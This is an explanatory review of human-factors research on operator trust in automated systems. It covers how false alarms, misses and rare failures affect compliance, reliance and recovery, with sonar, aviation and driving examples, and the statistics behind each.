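# Trust in autonomous systems and how false alarms and rare failures affect operators

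## What false alarms, failures, trust and reliance mean

Trust in automation is a topic within human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns operators, the people who supervise an automated or autonomous system and can act on its output, check it or override it. Pilots, ships' watch officers and drivers with a collision warning are all operators, and they can rely on automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

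### One alarm, four outcomes

An operator might, for example, monitor a sonar system that searches the seabed for mines. The system either sounds an alarm or stays silent for each object on the seabed. An alarm for a mine is a hit, and silence is a miss. An alarm for a rock is a false alarm, and silence is a correct silence. When deciding what to do, the operator knows whether the alarm has sounded but not whether the object is a mine.

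Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, describes how any detector produces these four outcomes. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, set out the standard picture. Suppose the sonar gives each object a score for how much it resembles a mine. Mines tend to score high and rocks tend to score low, but the two spreads of scores overlap, so some rocks outscore some mines. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two spreads. The alarm threshold is the score above which the system sounds. If both spreads follow normal curves of the same width, then

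d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of mines that set off the alarm, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that set it off, and z turns each share into a distance along the normal curve.

A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9. Its designer may think that missing one mine in ten is too many and lower the threshold until the system catches 99% of them. Because d′ has not changed, the false alarm rate rises to about 27%. Raising the threshold until only 1% of rocks set off the alarm lowers the hit rate to about 73%. At a fixed d′, reducing misses increases false alarms, and only a better sensor or algorithm can reduce both.

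Designers of safety systems usually accept more false alarms in order to have fewer misses. Wiczorek and Meyer describe this as a fail-safe approach, in which the threshold is so low that the slightest deviation from normal triggers an alarm, and most alarms are false. For warnings about moving hazards, the same trade-off depends on timing. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings for cars, points out that an earlier alert gives the driver longer to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may have mistaken something harmless for a hazard or the hazard may go away by itself.

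### Base rates and predictive values

The hit rate and the false alarm rate describe the detector. They do not answer the operator's question, which is how likely a mine is now that the alarm has sounded. For that the operator also needs the base rate, meaning how often the target is really present. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are true:

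PPV = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

NPV = [(1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − base rate)] ÷ [(1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − base rate) + (1 − hit rate) × base rate]

An operator could use the same detector on a training range, where instructors have made half of the objects dummy mines, and on a stretch of seabed where one object in a hundred is a mine.

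| Per 10,000 objects | Half are mines | One in a hundred is a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4,500 | 90 |
| Misses | 500 | 10 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Correct silences | 4,750 | 9,405 |
| PPV | about 95% | about 15% |
| NPV | about 90% | about 99.9% |

Nearly every alarm is true on the training range, but about 85% are false on the open seabed, even though the detector is equally good in both places. An operator who trained on the range before going to sea could easily conclude that the equipment had broken.

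The alarms at sea are still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that an object is a mine from one in a hundred to more than one in seven. Whether that justifies stopping the ship depends on the consequences of stopping and of missing a mine. The NPV of 99.9% is high partly because 99% of the objects were harmless to begin with. The absence of an alarm lowers the chance that an object is a mine from one in a hundred to about one in 940.

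Base rates also affect how closely an experiment resembles real service. Wiczorek and Meyer gave some of their participants an aid with a PPV and an NPV of 0.9, in a task where half of the items were faulty. If one item in a hundred were faulty, the same aid's PPV would fall to about 8%. Alarms in such experiments are therefore far more likely to be correct than those the same equipment would give most operators in the field.

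The term "false alarm rate" causes confusion because researchers calculate it in different ways. In signal detection theory, it is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, which is 5% for the sonar. Others use it to mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 85% for the same sonar at sea. Both differ from a count of false alarms per hour or per mile. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007), a simulator study of collision warnings, cites a road test with 66 drivers in which the system gave one warning per 100 miles and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. Nearly half of the warnings were therefore false, even though the rate per mile looks low.

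### Trust, compliance and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude: a person expects a human or machine agent to help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Vulnerability matters to the definition because an operator with nothing at stake has no need for trust.

The main rival definition, by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by proposing that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Lee and See define trust as an attitude because many other factors affect whether people act on it. An operator may trust an aid fully and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or doing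 so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever they think of the machine.

People's trust in a system does not always match their use of it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review studies in which people reported high trust in a system but chose to do the task by hand, and others in which people with low trust relied on a poor system, particularly when they were busy. Measuring trust by questionnaire and by behaviour can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same operator.

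Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which operators depend on automation where they should not, and too little leads to disuse, in which they neglect automation that would help them. Lee and See add that trust should match the system's abilities in each situation, not only on average. They use the term "specificity" for how closely trust follows changes in those abilities from one function, place or moment to the next. Suppose a sonar works well over sand and badly among boulders, but an operator trusts it moderately in both places. The operator's trust lacks specificity, so it is too low over sand and too high among boulders.

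Operators respond to an alarm system with two kinds of behaviour, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means taking the system's silence as a sign that all is well. Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineer, suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). The sonar operator complies by stopping to investigate an alarm, and relies on the system by sailing on without checking the raw sonar picture when there is no alarm. An operator can show much of one behaviour and little of the other. For example, a nervous operator might investigate every alarm but also study the raw picture whenever the system is silent.

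Compliance is worthwhile when the PPV is high enough, and reliance is worthwhile when the NPV is high enough. As one would expect, Drnec and colleagues report in their review that false alarms damage compliance and misses damage reliance, but whether each type of error affects only one response is a question for experiments. The cry-wolf effect, in which operators respond more slowly or less often to true alarms after many false ones, is a loss of compliance. Complacency, which means checking a system less often than its failure rate and the stakes call for, is excessive reliance.

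Researchers also use "compliance" and "reliance" differently. Meyer's 2001 paper treats them as two dimensions of trust, whereas Drnec and colleagues value the terms because they describe only what a person does, without assuming a cause. Lee and See use "reliance" for any use of automation, including switching it on. A finding that "reliance fell" may therefore mean that operators checked more when the system was silent, or only that they followed less of its advice.

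### Kinds of failure

A false alarm reports a danger or target that is not there. A nuisance alarm is correct by the system's own rules but gives the operator no useful information, as when the sonar sounds for a practice mine that the crew laid that morning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) draws the line slightly differently in *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), its guidance on cockpit alerts. It defines a false alert as one caused by a fault in the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances even though the system is working as designed, such as a warning about the aircraft's landing configuration when the crew has deliberately chosen a different flap setting. The sonar's alarm over a mine-shaped rock is therefore a nuisance alert under the FAA's definition, because nothing has broken, but a false alarm in signal detection theory,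 because there is no mine.

The FAA says both kinds of alert distract the crew, add to its workload and make errors more likely. It asks manufacturers to give crews a way to silence an alert caused by a fault, but the control should not be so easy to reach that pilots use it out of habit.

The difference matters because operators may respond differently to the two kinds of alarm. Lees and Lee tested 64 drivers in a simulator with no warnings, accurate warnings or one of two flawed systems. Each flawed system sounded 17 alarms, only 5 of which came before an event that required the driver to act. The other 12 came at random in one system, while in the other they came with visible but harmless events, such as a vehicle parking, so drivers could see what had set them off. Lees and Lee call the alarms of this second kind unnecessary, and these correspond to nuisance alarms in the sense above.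 The random alarms lowered trust and compliance, while the unnecessary ones fostered both. This was one simulator experiment with drivers aged 20 to 35, and Lees and Lee acknowledge that frequent unnecessary alarms may annoy drivers. Still, 29% of alarms were correct in both flawed systems, so that figure alone could not have predicted the difference in trust and compliance.

A miss is harder for the operator to discover than either kind of unwanted alarm. After a false alarm, somebody checks and finds a rock. But when the system misses a mine, no alarm sounds, just as when there is no mine, so the operator may never learn that the system failed unless the mine explodes or another ship finds it.

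Gradual loss of reliability is even harder to notice. Suppose growth on the sonar's housing weakens the echoes from mines, so that d′ falls from 2.9 to 2.0 over several months while the false alarm rate stays at 5%. The hit rate then falls from 90% to about 64%. Over 10,000 objects on the open seabed, misses more than triple, from 10 to 36. But the operator hears about 559 alarms instead of 585, most of them still false, and the NPV stays above 99%, so ordinary use of the system gives almost no hint of the decline.

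Most operators never encounter a rare catastrophic failure in service. If a system fails this way once in 100,000 hours on average, someone who works with it full time for ten years, or about 20,000 hours, has a little under one chance in five of seeing a failure. For the other four operators in five, the system is indistinguishable from a perfect one. Their trust may be well calibrated to everything they have seen, yet they may still be unready for the failure. Such a failure can also go unnoticed, as it did before the *Royal Majesty* grounded. The ship ran on a wrong course for a day while appearing to operate normally, with no sudden breakdown to prompt a response.

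A single percentage for "reliability" hides nearly all of this. On the open seabed, the example detector gives the right answer for about 95% of objects. A detector with its wires cut, which never sounds, gives the right answer for 99%, because only 1% of them are mines. Working detectors with the same percentage can also have opposite faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 objects are mines. A detector that misses 50 mines but never gives a false alarm is 95% reliable, and so is one that finds every mine but gives 50 false alarms. The first misses half the mines, while a third of the second's alarms are false. An operator should check the first detector's results when it stays silent and the second's when it sounds, but the 95% figure doesn't show which check is needed. It also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or clustered, or how much harm the worst of them would do.

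### Three views of what harms operators most

Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether false alarms or rare failures do more harm to operators' decisions. Some think frequent false alarms do, because operators learn to respond late or not at all, even to true alarms. Others think rare failures of dependable systems do, because operators stop checking a system that has long worked well and are unprepared to take over when it fails. A third view is that neither is harmful in itself, because operators respond to an alarm according to how likely it is to be true, and ignoring one that is seldom true can be sound judgement.

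All three can explain why a sailor ignores the two-hundredth false alarm of the week. They differ on whether false alarms do more damage than misses when two systems are equally accurate, and on whether one grave failure changes trust more than a steady run of small errors. They also differ on whether professional operators behave like laboratory participants, and on whether knowing how a system fails helps an operator use it better.

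## The case that frequent false alarms do the most harm

The idea that false alarms do the most harm goes back to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it, most fully in his book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). He argued that each false alarm makes a warning system less credible, so the next warning frightens people less. In his early experiments, he studied the fear of people waiting for a frightening event they could not avoid. Operators, however, can act on an alarm, and a loss of credibility may delay or prevent that action.

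Robert Sorkin, a psychologist who worked on signal detection, discussed the practical side of the problem in a short 1988 paper, *Why are people turning off our alarms?* The year before, a Conrail engine had run past trackside signals and into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 15 people died. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987), investigators found tape over a whistle in the Conrail cab that could have warned the engineer to slow down. The engineer told his union that he had not taped it, but other engineers said that crews sometimes muffled the whistle because it annoyed them.

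The whistle largely repeated what the signal lights in the cab already showed, so it was closer to a nuisance alarm than a false one. Annoyance can evidently be enough to make people silence an alarm, even one that works correctly. Construction workers have silenced proximity warnings that sounded too often, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Alarm Fatigue*, and UC San Francisco (2014) described similar behaviour among hospital staff. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse and largely blamed designers who set alarm thresholds without considering the base rate.

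### From one false alarm to the next

The harm builds up in steps, starting with interrupted work. Suppose a sonar alarm sounds while the operator is plotting the ship's course. The operator notices it at once, because designers make alarms hard to overlook, and stops plotting to check the sonar picture. The object turns out to be a rock. The operator has lost a few minutes, and perhaps made a mistake in the plot, for no benefit.

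After a false alarm, the operator expects a little less from answering the next one. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton cites a proposal by Hale and Glendon that the operator's first hypothesis about the next alarm will be that it is false too. The operator may finish plotting before looking, look for other evidence before acting, or not respond at all, and as a final step may switch the alarm off.

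Chance can speed this up. The sonar's PPV on the open seabed is 15%, so nearly one operator in five would find that the first ten alarms were all false, and could reasonably suspect that the system never works. An operator who has stopped checking alarms no longer learns which ones were true, so nothing corrects the low opinion.

*The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation in psychology, argues that false alarms lower compliance by reducing trust. But an operator who only kept count of true and false alarms might become just as slow to respond, so compliance might fall without any change in the operator's attitude.

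### Probability matching

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) set out to establish that the cry-wolf effect exists and to measure it. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and sounded alarms while the students worked. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, with green, yellow and red lights and matching sounds from civilian cockpits.

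About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were likely to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation with the same number of students and the same alarm reliabilities, adds that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on response rates.

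Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true can be a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a student who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time. Ignoring alarms at random is an even worse strategy when missing a danger is much worse than checking unnecessarily, as with mines.

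The sonar example shows how matching could affect a safety system. The table covers a hypothetical case in which 100 of 10,000 objects are mines. The operator cannot tell true alarms from false ones and responds to a random share of all alarms equal to the PPV.

| Alarm threshold | Mines that trigger the alarm | False alarms | PPV | Mines the operator investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | about 2,700 | about 4% | 3 or 4 |
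| Medium | 90 | 495 | about 15% | about 14 |
| High | 73 | 99 | about 42% | about 31 |

Lowering the threshold makes the detector catch more mines, but the operator then investigates fewer. This is the strongest argument for the view because it means a fail-safe threshold can make the ship less safe. Sorkin and David Woods had reached a related conclusion by analysing the detector and the person monitoring it as one system. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect alerts, summarises their work as showing that an automated aid helps only if its false alarms are fairly rare.

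The table goes beyond the evidence, however. Bliss and his co-authors did not test alarms that were true only 4% or 15% of the time, and operators who can easily check an alarm don't need to pick at random which ones to answer.

### False alarms and the operator's other work

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens, at the University of Illinois, studied operators who had several tasks at once and could check the alarms. In the two experiments of *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems for failures with the help of an alarm. They were worse at detecting system failures when the alarm was prone to false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it was prone to misses. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent, as Meyer's distinction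 suggests.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker while 39 student pilots flew similar missions, each with ten system failures. One group's alarm gave three false alarms and one miss, and another's gave three misses and one false alarm. The remaining pilots had either a perfect alarm or none.

Every group caught every failure when workload was low. Under high workload, pilots without an alarm caught 92% of failures, those with the miss-prone alarm 58%, and those with the false-alarm-prone alarm 42%. After an alarm sounded, pilots with the miss-prone system took about 4 seconds to look at the gauges. Those with the false-alarm-prone system took 16 seconds on average, then spent roughly another seven checking before they responded. The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was therefore mostly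 a delay, and it appeared when pilots were busy.

The misses also caused problems. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent 18.6% of their looking time on the gauges during quiet periods, compared with 5.7% for those with the perfect alarm. They also found fewer targets on the ground: 61%, compared with 75% in the false-alarm-prone group and 89% without an alarm, although these differences were not statistically reliable. The false-alarm-prone group still spent 11.3% of its looking time on the gauges. Wickens and his co-authors thought this might be because false alarms cause a general distrust, which would reduce reliance as well as compliance. But this alarm had also missed one failure in ten, so some checking made sense.

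### Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's experiment

The drone experiments contained only a few errors of each kind and measured performance on the other tasks too coarsely to settle the question. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) used a laboratory task with many more errors and measured the operator's other work continuously.

Thirty-two students steadied a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a gauge that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. Each 30-second trial had a new target value and safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and the student had to press a key if the gauge left that range. The gauge did so in half of the trials. The screen flashed green or red at the end of each trial to show whether the student had responded correctly.

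After 20 practice trials, the students completed 80 trials in one of four conditions. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that sounded whenever the gauge left the safe range. A third group had a "false-alarm aid" that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so it was always right when silent. The fourth had a "miss aid" that missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms, so it was always right when it sounded. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told students whether their aid was perfect and, if it was not, which kind of error it would make.

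| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm aid | Miss aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (d′ of student and aid together) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

(Dixon and colleagues' text gives the tracking errors of 98 and 131 the other way round while also stating that the perfect aid improved tracking. The table assumes that they swapped the two numbers.)

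Students with the false-alarm aid detected failures less well than students with no aid at all, and more slowly. Those with the miss aid did not differ reliably from the unaided group on either measure. Dixon and colleagues also recorded how often students agreed with the aid:

| What the aid did | Perfect aid | False-alarm aid | Miss aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounded correctly | 96% | 93% | 100% |
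| Sounded falsely | – | 35% | – |
| Stayed silent correctly | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Missed a failure | – | – | 5% |

Dixon and colleagues argue from these results that misses damage only reliance, while false alarms damage both compliance and reliance and therefore do more harm overall.

The evidence on compliance is good. After a true alarm, students with the false-alarm aid took about 1.3 seconds longer to respond than those with the perfect aid. They still accepted 93% of true alarms, although only 56% of their alarms were true, so they were not probability matching (accepting alarms about as often as alarms were true). They could check the gauge, and the delay suggests that they did.

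The detection scores are harder to interpret as a cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alarms after hearing too many false ones. The agreement rates imply that students with the false-alarm aid reported a failure in about 30% of the trials that had none, compared with 18% for students with the miss aid. They caught 93% of real failures, compared with 96% for the miss-aid group. Much of their poor score therefore came from believing false alarms.

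The main evidence that false alarms reduced reliance is tracking error before any alarm had sounded. Students who trusted the false-alarm aid's silence could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the ball, but this group tracked reliably worse than the perfect-aid group. The same was true in trials where the aid stayed silent throughout and nothing failed, though each student with the false-alarm aid had only eight of these. The agreement rates suggest the opposite, since students accepted the false-alarm aid's correct silences 92% of the time, almost exactly as often as students with the perfect aid did.

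The poorer tracking may also have causes other than a loss of reliance. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students could expect to need the gauge in most of them. Each trial had a new safe range to work out, and looking at it early was sensible preparation. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because these students took longer to decide once the alarm sounded. But students who had to verify alarms would be slower than students who did not, whether or not they had looked early. Preparation could therefore still explain the poorer tracking. Distraction could too, since the false-alarm aid sounded 72 times and the miss aid only eight.

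The comparison between the two faulty aids is weaker still for tracking. Each group had eight students, except the miss group, which had seven after the researchers excluded one who had tracked unusually badly. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically reliable. Dixon and colleagues can fairly claim that false alarms slowed responses and lowered detection more than misses did in this task. The results can plausibly be read as showing that false alarms also reduce reliance, but the experiment was small.

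Telling students which error to expect also matters. Operators in service have to learn how a system errs for themselves, and they may discover false alarms long before misses.

### Why false alarms might weigh more

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more harm because people notice them more easily than misses. If operators judge a system by the errors they notice, many false alarms could persuade them that it is unreliable in general, and they might then also doubt that all is well when it gives no alarm.

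The coloured flash at the end of each trial helped expose misses as well, so the experiment was not a clean test of this idea. The idea may apply better at sea, where no flash reveals a missed mine.

Errors can also be obvious because the task is easy. Madhavan (2014) argues in *Is ignorance bliss?* that security screeners are much less likely to trust a system that makes errors they would not have made themselves. Madhavan and colleagues had earlier tested this in two experiments where people searched for targets with an imperfect aid. The aid erred only on difficult trials for some participants. For others, it erred on both easy and difficult trials or, in one experiment, only on easy ones.

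People who saw the aid make mistakes on easy trials, where they hardly needed help, trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they needed more help, and became more willing to report a target, which lowered their overall performance.

Misses and false alarms had similar effects in these experiments, which implies that an obvious miss can do as much damage as an obvious false alarm. This limits the argument from noticeability. False alarms would then do more harm only where operators usually notice them and seldom notice misses. That is true of many alarm systems, but not of those where a miss quickly causes visible harm. Noticing an unwanted alarm also doesn't always damage trust, as Lees and Lee found with drivers who could see what had triggered it.

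### What the view asks of designers

Someone who accepts this view would judge an alarm system by its PPV at the base rate of real service, as well as by how few dangers it misses. The first remedy is a better sensor or algorithm. Designers can also remove alarms that repeat what operators already know. Stanton notes that a reading that hovers around its alarm limit can breed distrust by setting off the alarm repeatedly. A short delay or a margin around the limit would prevent much of this. The sound of the alarm may also help. Fallon's thesis on spoken alarms, *Combating Cry Wolf* (2004), found that alarms listeners perceived as urgent reduced the cry-wolf effect. However, if designers made every alarm sound urgent, urgency would become meaningless.

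On this view, designers should raise the threshold and accept more misses where these measures are not enough. Whether that is wise depends on how operators respond to alarms. In the sonar example, moving from the medium to the high threshold would lose about 17 mines in every 100 if the operator answered every alarm, but an operator who matched probabilities would find about 17 more. Not all operators behave like the students. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no cry-wolf effect among en route controllers.

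## The case that rare failures of dependable systems do the most harm

When designers cut false alarms, the system seldom needs the operator's attention. People who worry most about rare failures think this is dangerous, because it leaves the operator out of practice when the system does fail.

The classic statement of this view is *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She described a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

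### Bainbridge's ironies

An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong with the process, which is when they need more skill than usual.

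Knowledge fades in the same way. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not attend effectively to a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. She concluded that detecting unlikely faults requires an automatic alarm. But someone must also notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log helps little, since they can copy down figures without taking them in.

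Automatic control can also hide a fault while it grows. If a tank leaks slowly, for example, an automatic valve may let in more liquid to hold the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the tank is leaking faster than the fully open valve can refill it.

Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that practice. If she was right, a good safety record in the first years after automation is weak evidence of how well the next generation of operators will cope.

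She argues from existing research and industrial experience, so her paper does not measure how often operators miss the failures of a dependable system. Psychologists tested that in the following decade.

### Complacency in a flight simulation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The automation missed some, and the participants had to catch these themselves.

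Some participants used automation that caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance.

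The effect appeared only when participants had other tasks to do at the same time. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or changing.

This supports Bainbridge only indirectly. The experiment compared automation that performed steadily with automation whose performance changed. Some people in the steady group had a poor system, so the result does not show that operators become complacent only when automation is dependable. The automation also failed repeatedly, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with failures that operators hardly ever see.

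Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to her case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines together. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. Because each person had only one failure to find, the researchers measured success by how many people in each group noticed it.

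People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The simple vigilance group declined in the same way, which suggests that some of the loss came from ordinary attention fatigue, not trust in the automation. The group that only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

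In both experiments, then, people could watch automation well if they had nothing else to do. Operators in service rarely have that luxury, because employers often buy automation precisely so that one person can do more jobs. (Some researchers defend this neglect as a sensible use of limited attention.)

Even one failure in half an hour is frequent by the standards of real equipment. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses might take years to occur, and no laboratory can keep participants that long. The argument about failures that rare therefore has to rest partly on arithmetic.

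### What a clean record can tell an operator

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time an operator uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An operator who has seen no failures can ask how high *p* could be before such a clean record became surprising. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

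p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate is about 3 in 1,000, or one failure in 333 uses. If the true rate were higher, the operator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure by now.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 333 | about 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 37% |
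| 1 in 10,000 | about 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 99% |

If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, an operator has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 uses. The last two rows are the most troubling, because a clean record is almost as likely with the worse system as with one that is ten times safer. After 1,000 uses without a failure, an operator who began with no idea which of the two systems they were using would have learned almost nothing about which it was.

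The operator would need 30,000 uses without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000. At ten uses a day and 250 working days a year, that takes 12 years. Even then, the bound holds only if future uses resemble past ones, so 30,000 uses of a sonar over sand without a failure would be weak evidence of how it will perform among boulders.

Even a perfectly attentive operator would face these limits, but a manufacturer or fleet manager can detect rare failures more easily by combining reports from many operators. If 100 operators each used the system 1,000 times, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about ten failures in total. About 90 of the operators would have seen none, and would learn of the problem only if somebody collected the reports and passed them on.

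### Noticing a loss of reliability

Experience might be more useful when a system fails often enough for people to count the failures. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when such a system gets worse without warning. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches.

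Each participant completed 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with a training phase, usually 60 trials long, in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. The aid's errors were false alarms in some scenarios and misses in others. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had become less reliable than in training.

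Tan and colleagues then estimated how large a loss it would take for participants to have a 50% chance of reporting a failure. After 100 trials, the estimate was 4.6 points for an aid that started at 90% and 2.5 points for one that started at 75%, so participants with the better aid needed a larger decline before they reported a failure. The difference was statistically reliable after 80 and 100 trials but not earlier. After only 20 trials, the estimates for both aids were rough because they were above 15 points, well beyond the largest loss in the experiment.

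It would be easy to conclude that people with a good aid are worse at noticing its decline. The fitted curves suggest otherwise. For a typical participant, they imply the following chances of having reported a failure by trial 100:

| Actual loss of reliability | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

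With the poorer aid, participants reported a failure in nearly a third of scenarios where nothing had changed. Much of their apparent advantage came from being more willing to press the button. If we treat the participant as a detector of decline, sensitivity (d′) to the 5-point loss is about 1.0 with the poorer aid and 1.5 with the better one. Participants distinguished decline from no decline more accurately with the better aid, but they needed stronger evidence before reporting it.

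The greater accuracy arose because the same five-point drop in reliability is easier to notice when errors are rarer. When reliability falls from 90% to 85%, errors rise by half, from about 10 to 15 in 100 trials, but when it falls from 75% to 70%, they rise by only a fifth, from about 25 to 30. Participants with the better aid were still slower to act on this clearer evidence. Tan and colleagues suggest that high early reliability leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

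Participants were well placed to notice a decline because they knew that the aid might get worse, could check every output and had a button for reporting a decline. In real use, operators often have none of these advantages. If an aid's error rate doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the expected number of errors in 100 trials would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2, which nobody could notice from experience alone.

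### More automation and harder recovery

Bainbridge's argument also implies that the share of the work a system takes over matters, as well as its reliability. Researchers call this share the degree of automation (DOA). An aid that highlights two aircraft on converging paths has a lower degree than one that also recommends a course change, and a system that makes the change itself has a higher degree still.

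Christopher Wickens coined the term "lumberjack effect" for the idea that the more a system automates, the more it helps while it works and the more it hurts when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. He and several colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the meta-analysis against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

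The original experiments measured performance in very different ways, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people performed. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical), and averaged it across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
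|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in and what it is about to do. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, but the other three results were significant. More automation was associated with better routine work and poorer recovery, though the link with recovery was modest and came from only nine experiments.

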